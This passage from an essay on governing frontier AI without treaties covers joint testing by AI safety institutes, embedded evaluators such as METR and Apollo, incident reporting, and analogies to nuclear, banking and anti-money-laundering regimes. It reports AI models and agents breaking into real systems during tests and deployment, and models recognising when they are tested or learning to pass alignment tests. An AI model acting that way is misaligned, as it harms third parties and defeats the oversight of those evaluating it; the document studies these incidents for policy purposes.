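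The third test, in July 2025, was on agents. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the test's subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Again, the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, and did not try to judge whether any model was safe.

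The institutes' tests are useful because Japan doesn't have to repeat a test if it trusts a British result, and neither country gains by cheating. But the institutes could download the models in the first two tests without asking anyone, so those two tests are no evidence that a developer would show an unreleased model to ten governments at once.

In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Its topics include how to get the best performance out of a model, since a model that fails a careless test may pass a better one. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a Canadian proposal that evaluators be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive details about weapons, cyberattacks and ways around a model's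 safeguards. That seems right, although it would leave readers unable to check the results that matter most.

Individual institutes can go much further than the network when a developer cooperates. UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI had turned on internet access, as it usually did at the time, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI disclosed this alarming behaviour in a report on 4 August 2026, but its own test had caused the harm, and it has since changed its practice on internet access. Inspectors with treaty powers would face the same danger, because the surest way to learn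 whether a model can attack networks is to have it attempt an attack.

### The International AI Safety Report

Most countries have no institute of this kind, but they can use the International AI Safety Report, which governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about a hundred experts contribute, and some thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate advisers. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

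The AI report's writers have the final say over its text. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line, which gives each government a chance to soften a sentence. The AI report avoids that problem, partly by making no policy recommendations. It could help supply the shared assessment of the risks that Chatham House thinks any agreement needs.

But the experts have no right to see a company's records, so they work largely from published research. The 2026 edition explains that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, but the experts can't find out how a particular developer's unreleased model has behaved recently.

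### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, points out that the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who sees only the finished model also can't tell whether the company monitors all its internal uses of the model. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

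In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot lasted a few weeks and is a useful precedent because four competitors gave the same outside organization access at the same time.

Anthropic went further in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The journalist Dmytro Syzov reports in *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (2026) that the six researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. This slightly overstates METR's authority, because bank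 examiners can demand documents by law, whereas METR is there by invitation. But METR can publish its findings, while bank examiners' reports are normally confidential.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The terms for Apollo are in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the company's statements at the time, and those for Transluce, a non-profit, are in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

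| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk team | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected test records |
| What the company can withhold from the public | Narrow categories such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
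| What the evaluator can do about it | Say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified | Explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Say whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and give the full version to a board committee |

Transluce warns that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily and thinks it plausibly satisfies the White House accord, but not Altman's pledge.

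The restriction on internal-only models is probably the most serious one. Apollo argues for working inside companies on the grounds that some of the worst risks arise before release, but Transluce can't publish its results about those risks. The committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see them, but nobody is required to show them to a government.

Apollo has accepted an unusual restriction on publishing what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation. If an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only with OpenAI's formal confirmation or after establishing it some other way, perhaps from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also lets the company keep an employee's warning from the public when Apollo can't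 establish it independently.

Money matters less in these AI evaluations than in ordinary auditing, where the client pays the auditor. METR took no payment for its recent work at Anthropic, and Transluce took none either. But the company still decides whether to invite them back, and an evaluator whose reputation depends on rare access risks losing that access if it criticizes the company harshly.

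### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews suggest that evaluators can still be fairly blunt. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. They used only Anthropic's internal report and worked under older terms that let the company veto the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

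Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

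This "low risk" finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that is harmless only because it isn't capable enough stops being harmless when it improves. METR soon had evidence of how fast that was happening. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed data on computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

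METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

For this work Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one in its October announcement. METR said Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report or the missing information because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers (White, 2026). White accepted that this "makes it hard for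 others to verify METR's work".

Both reasons may be sincere, and the second is a safety argument. But Parliament must now take METR's word for something METR was able to check, and it cannot find out whether the deleted evidence would have persuaded anyone else. A government wanting to base a rule on such findings would need at least a few officials who could read them in full.

### Auditing a limit on development

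Martin and Kelly are more optimistic about what outsiders can check. They argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier* (Just Security, November 2026) that constraints on AI development can be independently audited. Whether they are right depends a good deal on the constraint.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that discussion of auditing is ahead of the science. Companies rarely make precise claims about loss of control that an auditor could confirm or refute. An honest auditor could confirm a developer's good score on an alignment test without learning more about the risk, because it's hard to tell whether the model is safe or has merely learned to do well on that test.

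A limit on the speed of progress falls somewhere in between. White says that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation to include a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Suppose a company had promised not to exceed 1.5 times its earlier rate. METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so most people would conclude that the company had gone too fast. But other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and a company disputing the finding would choose the method that gave 1.1.

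The computing power used in a training run is easier to audit than whether a model will stay under control, because two auditors working from the same logs should get nearly the same figure. The company would still have to show that it had handed over the logs for all its data centres. Martin and Kelly's claim is therefore strongest for limits on computing power and weakest for a promise that a model will stay under control, which is the promise people mostly want to check. Limits on computing power are harder to check between rival states, because neither side would let the other choose the auditor.

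### Computer emergency teams

An evaluator visits for a few weeks, but accidents can happen at any time. Internet security faced an unexpected emergency in November 1988, when the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted large parts of the internet. Komaitis describes the first response as fragmented and uncoordinated. The US government then funded a coordination centre (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, and other countries, companies and universities set up their own emergency teams. In 1990 these teams created the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) to exchange warnings and help one another across borders.

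FIRST now has hundreds of members in around a hundred countries, and none of them needed a treaty to join. A new team needs existing members to sponsor it, so members have some reason to trust one another. They label what they share with colours:

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the people in the conversation |
| Amber | The recipient's organisation, and clients who need to know |
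| Green | The wider security community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who ignores it can expect to receive less information in future. This is a good way to address AI companies' frequent concern that a detailed warning can help attackers. A developer could send a warning labeled "red" to three competitors within an hour and one labeled "clear" to everybody a month later.

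CERT has also put pressure on companies that would rather keep software flaws quiet. Its long-standing policy is to publish a flaw 45 days after first hearing of it, even if the manufacturer hasn't fixed it or responded. None of OpenAI's assessors has a comparable right to publish.

Politics has also affected FIRST's membership. It suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export rules, and its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022. A similar body for AI would probably lose members in the same way during a crisis, when it would be needed most.

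### Who noticed OpenAI's agents

AI companies had no such system when their agents began breaking into other people's computers in 2026. In the middle of that year, OpenAI's agents entered websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and OpenAI didn't notice. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that researchers at Transluce found the intrusions and that OpenAI confirmed them in late September. It is less clear when the two agencies found out, or from whom.

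Some other incidents are better dated. Görgen describes the Australian case, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Anthropic's.

| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents on US government websites | Mid-2026 | Transluce found it | OpenAI confirmed it publicly in late September |
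| OpenAI's agent in Australia's Medicare portal | June 2026 | OpenAI learned of it in August | OpenAI told the government on 10 September |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 in another organisation's system | January 2026 | Anthropic found it in August | Anthropic had told those affected by 9 September |

OpenAI sent its warning about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, to a public mailbox. A few days later it published its own protocol for reporting incidents and a list of incidents that left this one out. It has since apologised. Some of this could be mere disorganisation. A shared directory with a phone number for each government would have solved the mailbox problem, and every government and company would have had reason to keep it up to date.

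The omission is harder to fix. An emergency team that reports an attack is usually helping the victim, so it has little reason to hide anything, but an AI developer that reports its own agent admits that it caused the attack and may be sued. The governments and companies that signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security in November 2026 recognised the value of sharing such reports, but a company needs a stronger incentive to report an incident that embarrasses it.

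Anthropic's case suggests that outside evaluators can help uncover incidents even before they find anything themselves. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and reported three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it came across a group that the search had missed and found a fourth incident, a break-in from January. Anthropic then widened the search to some 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Perhaps it would have found the break-in anyway, but it had not done so in the roughly seven months before it collected the transcripts for METR.

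Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI since July, which would define how companies report incidents. He objects that companies which hid their own incidents shouldn't write the rules. The companies do know which details are useful, and a common format would be welcome, but they have a conflict of interest in setting deadlines. In the Australian case, a rule requiring OpenAI to report within 72 hours of discovery would have been awkward for the company.

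### Peer review in nuclear power

The nuclear industry has the longest experience of companies inspecting one another to prevent a catastrophe. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators from East and West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989. No parliament ratified it, but nearly every operator of a commercial nuclear power station belongs.

In a WANO peer review, a team of perhaps twenty or more engineers and managers, mostly from other operators, spends two to three weeks at a power station. They watch people work in the control room and on maintenance jobs, interview staff, and compare what they see with WANO's standards. They then tell the station's managers, and often the company's chief executive, what needs to improve. WANO keeps the reports confidential, which most operators accept as necessary for candour. A shift supervisor is more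 likely to admit that a procedure doesn't work if the admission won't be published.

WANO can't shut a reactor or fine anyone. It influences operators because they fear embarrassment in front of colleagues, could lose their membership, and know that one operator's accident can close everyone else's reactors. Its American counterpart, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), has more leverage because it grades power stations and shares the grades with other chief executives, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums.

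INPO had complained for years about the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania, but its private criticism had much more effect once the government regulator had shut the plant. The regulator closed it in March 1987, after operators had been caught sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing report on its recovery plan, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

WANO's effect is difficult to measure. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell by more than half worldwide in the years after 1990. But regulators were also getting stricter and operators were replacing old equipment, and there is no group of similar operators outside WANO to compare with. The obvious evidence against WANO's effectiveness is Fukushima, whose owner, Tepco, was a member when a tsunami overwhelmed the station in 2011. WANO's reviewers had concentrated on how people ran a station,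 and much less on whether its design could survive such a wave. Afterwards, WANO's members agreed to reviews every four years and gave more attention to design and emergencies.

AI developers would find it hard to copy this directly. Nuclear operators in different countries rarely compete for customers, so a French engineer can spend three weeks in a Japanese control room without learning anything that would seriously harm the host's business. A Google engineer who spent three weeks inside OpenAI would learn valuable trade secrets. METR and the government institutes can send people without that conflict of interest, but they still need somebody to step in, as the regulator did at Peach Bottom, when a company ignores them.

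## Why companies and states would join and comply

The owner of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant took its peers' complaints seriously only after the regulator shut the plant down. AI developers and governments will probably also need to face serious consequences before they keep burdensome promises. The main threat in non-treaty arrangements is exclusion, which means losing customers, suppliers or partners. This threat is far more serious for some members than for others.

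### When cheating doesn't pay

As with voluntary commitments, a member that cares only about gains and losses will follow a rule if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the loss from exclusion, is greater than the gain from cheating.

Halvik, an invented company, sells access to its AI model, mostly to customers abroad. It has promised to run safety tests that cost $40 million. If it were caught skipping them, its foreign customers would leave for two years, and it would lose $300 million in profit each year.

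Torland is an invented state with its own chip factories and frontier developers. It has promised to let outsiders test its largest models, but it is thinking of training a military model in secret. Its government values the lead this would give it at $50 billion. If other countries found out, they would stop buying Torland's AI services for two years, which would cost Torland $8 billion in total.

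| | Halvik | Torland |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating | $40 million | $50 billion |
| Chance of being caught | 25% | 50% |
| Loss from exclusion | $600 million | $8 billion |
| Expected loss | $150 million | $4 billion |
| Best choice | Comply | Cheat |

Halvik would comply as long as the chance of being caught was above about 7%, so better monitoring can prevent it from cheating. Inspections alone cannot deter Torland, because it would gain more from cheating than it would lose from the full penalty, even if it were certain to be caught. It would lose so little because it makes its own chips and models, and other countries can only stop buying from it.

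Nobody can reliably price a military lead, and a real government might value it at far more or far less than $50 billion. But the difference between the two cases depends on whether the others control something the cheat needs, not on the exact figure.

Getting caught also has to lead to exclusion. If Halvik's customers value its model enough to forgive it three out of every four times it is caught, the chance of punishment falls from 25% to about 6%, and cheating becomes worthwhile. Customers of a leading AI developer may well be that patient, as browser makers were with Symantec.

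### What changes when the dealings continue

Halvik has more to lose when it deals with the same customers repeatedly. If they left for good after it was caught cheating, it would lose $300 million in profit every year. At a discount rate of 10%, that lost profit is worth about $3 billion today, so a 1.4% chance of being caught would be enough to deter it. Cheating repeatedly is also riskier than cheating once, because a company with a 10% chance of being caught each year has a better than even chance of being caught within seven years.

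If the relationship lasts, Torland can also lose its rival's restraint. Suppose the rival accepts the same tests, its acceptance is worth $15 billion a year to Torland, and it would abandon the tests if it discovered the secret model. If Torland looks only two years ahead, its expected loss is half of $38 billion, or $19 billion, and it still cheats. Over ten years, ignoring discounting, the expected loss is half of $158 billion, or $79 billion, and it complies. This kind of reciprocity kept SALT II going. It won't do much to restrain a government that expects someone to win the AI race by 2028.

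A permanently excluded company has no reason to improve, and customers who have lost it as a supplier will be tempted to let it back in. A shorter exclusion with clear terms for return is less severe but more credible.

### Why large agreements tend to unravel

In his 1994 paper *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett examined what happens when countries can punish a member for leaving an agreement only by doing less for the common good themselves. He defined an agreement as self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

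A simple version of the model has ten identical countries. Each decides how much work to do on a shared problem, such as preventing an AI catastrophe. Every unit of work benefits each country by 1, whoever does it, and a country that does *q* units loses *q*²/2. A country acting alone does one unit, because it would lose more from a second than it would gain. Members of an agreement take one another's benefits into account, so in a group of *k* countries each member does *k* units.

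| Members | Net benefit to each member | What a member would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

With no agreement, each country gets a payoff of 9.5. If all ten cooperated, each would get 50, but a country that left would get 81.5, because it would benefit from nearly all of the others' work and do almost none itself. The largest stable agreement has three members, who get 11.5 each.

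Barrett found that a self-enforcing agreement can have many members only when cooperation would achieve little more than each country would achieve alone. He reached a similar result for repeated dealings in which countries can renegotiate, because members may prefer to forgive a violation when punishing it would hurt them. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that an agreement achieves much.

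Barrett's result is somewhat less discouraging for AI than for climate change. Three average countries can do little about global emissions, but an agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most frontier developers. However, the countries in his model are identical and worry only about the shared problem, while the United States and China also worry about each other.

### Clubs and the penalty they need

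In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed using trade penalties to discourage free-riding on climate policy. Members of a climate club would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. A country that stayed out would still benefit from the members' emissions cuts, but its exports to them would face the tariff.

Nordhaus simulated climate clubs in a model with 15 regions. Without penalties, the only stable outcome was almost no cooperation. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of a few per cent on non-members was enough to bring in nearly every region. At $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff was too weak, because a club that demands more of its members needs a larger penalty for staying out.

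The penalty also depends on how much of the world has already joined. Suppose a country saves $2 billion a year by leaving its AI developers unregulated and exports $50 billion in goods that a club would penalise. The club charges 5%, and we assume for simplicity that the exporters bear the whole cost.

| Share of the exports that go to club members | Annual cost of staying out | Does the country join? |
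|---|---|---|
| 40% | $1 billion | No |
| 80% | $2 billion | Indifferent |
| 90% | $2.25 billion | Yes |

A club therefore needs large markets among its first members. The European Union could start one for AI, but its own companies would pay more for foreign technology, and the countries it penalised might retaliate. Nordhaus's model leaves out such retaliation. The American government has already objected to foreign rules for American technology companies.

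### How bank supervisors agree on rules

Financial regulators have built the most successful non-treaty bodies that set rules for dangerous private companies. Central bank governors from the G10, a group of ten large economies, set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision at the end of 1974, after the collapse of the German bank Herstatt caused losses in several countries. The committee's standards have no legal force, so each member has to write them into its own law.

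The first Basel accord, in 1988, required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose money. Holding more of it makes a bank safer but can reduce its profits, so every country wanted the others to raise their requirements first.

The United States and Britain broke that deadlock. In January 1987 they announced a joint standard and implied that foreign banks in New York and London might have to meet it too. Japan, whose banks held comparatively little capital and were expanding quickly abroad, then began negotiating seriously and accepted a common standard within the year. Basel has no treaty, but the two states with the most important financial centres got it started by threatening to restrict access to them.

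After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 governments created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to coordinate this work. According to the FSB's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026), the board brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions and consults about 70 more. Since 2011 it has published a list of global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the whole financial system. The Basel Committee scores banks on their size, complexity, international activity, connections to other banks, and how hard they would be to replace. Banks with high scores must hold extra capital. For example, a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets and a 2% surcharge must hold another $20 billion.

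Stauffacher considers international banking regulation a closer model for AI than civil aviation, because governments agreed on strict rules for the few most dangerous institutions and left ordinary banking to each country. Those rules are not based on a binding agreement, but he wants one for the most dangerous AI models.

The rules changed national law. In 2016 the Basel Committee reviewed the five jurisdictions where these banks had their headquarters, including China, the EU and the United States, and found that all five complied with the surcharge standard. Compliance is worse when a rule is expensive for domestic banks. In 2014 the committee judged the EU "materially non-compliant" with its broader capital rules, and the EU suffered no penalty. The United States and Britain both missed the January 2023 deadline for the final part of those rules.

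The system also failed an important test in March 2023, when Credit Suisse, a bank on the FSB's list, was close to collapse. Regulators had spent years preparing a plan to wind it down, but the Swiss government instead used emergency powers to arrange a takeover by UBS. A government facing an emergency may well ignore the procedure it agreed with others.

National supervisors enforce the Basel standards. They can inspect a bank's books, order it to raise capital and withdraw its licence. Basel gave officials with those powers common rules to apply, but most governments have no comparable official for AI.

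### The lists of the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, puts pressure on countries that had no part in writing its rules. Those rules are 40 recommendations rather than a treaty. Experts from other countries visit each jurisdiction, compare its laws and practice with the recommendations, and publish their grades. Countries with serious weaknesses go on one of two lists, which the FATF updates three times a year. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix their problems by certain dates. The FATF asks all other countries to apply extra checks or countermeasures to those on the "black list".

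Listing can push a country to change its laws quickly. Thailand had been under review for two years when the FATF moved it to a more serious category in February 2012. The Thai parliament passed a law against terrorist financing about a year later, and the FATF removed the country from its list in June 2013.

Thailand might have passed the law anyway, but in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were more likely than comparable unlisted ones to criminalize terrorist financing in the way the FATF wanted. The effect was stronger in countries that depended more on international finance, as the comparison of Halvik and Torland would suggest.

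Researchers disagree about how much money listed countries lose. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. Earlier research by Robert Kudrle found no consistent effect on banking in tax havens that international bodies blacklisted in the early 2000s. Investors may be reacting partly to the problems that got a country listed, rather than to the listing itself. A government may still change its laws because it fears a loss, even if listing would not have caused one.

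Better laws don't necessarily lead to better conduct. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had laws that adequately met its standards, up from 36% in 2012, but many still applied them poorly. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies. Many were willing to create an anonymous company without proper identification. Firms in the tax havens that had faced the most international pressure followed the rules better than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

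In 2016 the FATF gave the United States a failing grade on its company ownership rules but never put it on a list. American banks and the dollar are too important for other countries to treat the United States as they treated Thailand. This weakness would be worse in a list of countries that fail to regulate frontier AI, because the countries most likely to escape listing build most of the models.

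Banks and investors impose the losses on listed countries partly out of prudence and partly under legal pressure. EU law requires a bank in Frankfurt to carry out extra checks when it handles payments from a high-risk country, and its regulator can fine it for failing to. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay American authorities $1.9 billion after it failed to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering money. After penalties like that, some banks drop risky customers. An FATF for AI could publish a list just as easily, but cloud companies would have much less reason to act on it unless their own governments punished them for ignoring it.

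### Certifying whole countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar arrangement for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies. To qualify, a country would need laws that met the organisation's minimum standards and a regulator able to enforce them. Member states would refuse imports of products whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to export specialised chips to that country.

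Suppose a Brazilian carmaker uses a voice assistant trained in an uncertified country. Canada, as a member, would bar the car from its market. The carmaker would probably switch to another assistant, and the original assistant's developer would lose a customer because of its own government's laws. The developer would then have a reason to lobby for regulation.

Trager and colleagues add a rule to stop governments from going easy on their friends. To keep its certificate, a country would have to enforce the trade restrictions in its own law. Each member would normally prefer that others bear the cost of punishing a country that breaks the rules, but a member that failed to punish it would now put its own exports at risk.

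National regulators would deal with developers directly, so foreign inspectors would see fewer trade secrets. Small countries without the staff to monitor developers could ask the organisation to do it for them. Trager and colleagues think the organisation wouldn't need a treaty to give it authority, because members would enforce the standards through their own trade laws. They suggest that a small group of countries could start without waiting for the rest.

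Aviation and shipping already have this kind of enforcement. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries supervise their airlines according to international standards. If a country doesn't, the agency can prohibit its airlines from operating in the United States. Port officials similarly detain or turn away ships from countries that fall short. But the standards come from the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Maritime Organization, which are both based on treaties. The two cases are therefore good evidence that states can enforce standards separately, but weaker evidence that they can write them without a treaty.

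Customs officers would find AI much harder to inspect than a ship. A company can use a foreign model to write its software, check its contracts or design a part, and the finished product may show no sign of it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is difficult to control and that trade rules would have to evolve. Hosted services are easier to control because a government can order companies not to buy them.

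The United States is a larger problem because it has no federal licensing system for frontier models and would probably fail to qualify. Members would have to refuse products made with American AI, which by now would include a large share of the world's software. This would hurt members more than it would hurt the United States. The organisation could avoid this by setting standards low enough for the United States to pass, or by starting with a narrow category such as AI for power grids, where buyers already ask detailed questions about their suppliers.

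### Carney's technology stability board

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, has brought the financial model into current diplomacy. He ran the Bank of Canada during the 2008 crisis, later ran the Bank of England, and chaired the Financial Stability Board for seven years. When the American government cut off foreign access to some of Anthropic's models in June 2026, he compared the world's reliance on a few AI models with the links between banks that spread the 2008 crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*.

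Talks with AI executives that month included the idea of a new body. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a forum where countries could agree on standards, and that Carney likened it to the FSB. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis reportedly wanted the United States to lead any such effort. By September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was discussing an AI safety organisation with his G7 counterparts, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

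Carney has also taken the subject to China. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November, he proposed methods for monitoring AI and a way to share lessons from incidents, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). In its account of his meeting with Xi Jinping, Canada promised closer cooperation but named no mechanism or timetable. On 3 December, Solomon told reporters that a global board needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

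A board like the FSB could be useful even without powers. It could maintain a list of systemically important developers, ask members to apply stricter rules to them, and publish comparisons of how members had done so. Governments could create it with a communiqué. But the FSB relies on finance ministries and supervisors to carry out its recommendations, and an AI board would often be advising governments that had no equivalent bodies.

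An international body's membership matters as much as its powers. The G7 could move faster than a larger group, but it excludes China. Krasodomski argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails, as long as it wins the support of both the United States and China. The G20 includes both countries, and it created the Financial Stability Board (FSB), but it did so in the months after a financial collapse. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) makes much the same argument as Leicht, that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Financial regulation gives that view some support, since the Basel Committee was also created after a bank failure.

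### Insurance and public contracts

Insurers can reward safe behaviour without joining any international body. They can refuse to cover a careless developer, require it to have an outside audit, or charge it higher premiums, as the nuclear industry's insurer can with power stations that have poor grades. This could work well for ordinary AI accidents, such as a customer service agent promising refunds it shouldn't.

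A company can't lose more than it owns, so its own loss from a catastrophe can be far smaller than the damage it causes. For example, a developer worth $10 billion might have a model with a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $10 million. A safety measure that halves the risk would reduce the expected damage by $500 million a year and the developer's expected loss by $5 million. If the measure costs $40 million a year, a developer that considers only its own losses won't pay for it.

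A law could require the developer to carry $100 billion of insurance. A fair premium would be about $100 million a year, so halving the risk would save the developer $50 million a year, more than the measure costs. No developer would buy that much cover voluntarily, because most of it would protect other people. The United States made cover compulsory for nuclear reactors in 1957, but also limited the industry's liability because private insurers would not cover the whole risk. Insurers would also need to know which developers are safer, and the outside evaluators working within AI companies are only beginning to learn how to judge that.

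Governments can use their own spending in a similar way. Since 2014 Britain has required suppliers on certain government contracts to hold a basic cybersecurity certificate. A group of governments could agree to buy AI only from developers that submit to outside tests, and no company could rightly complain of being forced. The effect depends on the size of the contracts. A developer with $20 billion in revenue won't change its most important plans for a $50 million contract, though it might hire an auditor.

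Governments also want things from AI other than safety, and they can use their purchasing power to press developers to loosen their limits. In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to exclude Anthropic from defence work after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

### Laws that turn promises into duties

A legislature can take a standard that companies already accept and punish those that break it. The European Union did this with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs. Signatories can use the code to show that they meet those duties, while other developers must show it another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

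California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state's attorney general seek a penalty from a company that doesn't follow its own framework. The law makes something like the Seoul commitments binding on developers that do business in California. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

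The size of the penalty matters as much as the duty. Suppose Halvik, which gains $40 million by skipping its tests, has annual revenue of $4 billion.

| Penalty | Loss if caught | Chance of being caught that would deter Halvik |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign customers leave for two years | $600 million | Above 7% |
| Maximum EU fine, at 3% of worldwide revenue | $120 million | Above 33% |
| Maximum California fine for one violation | $1 million | No chance is high enough |

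California's fine would be a poor deterrent by itself, but Halvik could also lose customers if the attorney general sued. Another weakness is that the law gives companies a reason to write frameworks they can't break. For example, promising to "consider" a pause carries much less legal risk than promising to pause.

These laws affect developers well beyond the places that passed them. An American or Chinese developer that sells its model in Europe has to follow European law, even without a treaty. But it can also withhold its model, as Meta did with some new models in 2024 because it found the EU's regulatory environment too unpredictable. So the EU can't impose a burden greater than the value of its market to the developer, and this market gives it no leverage over a military laboratory that sells nothing there.

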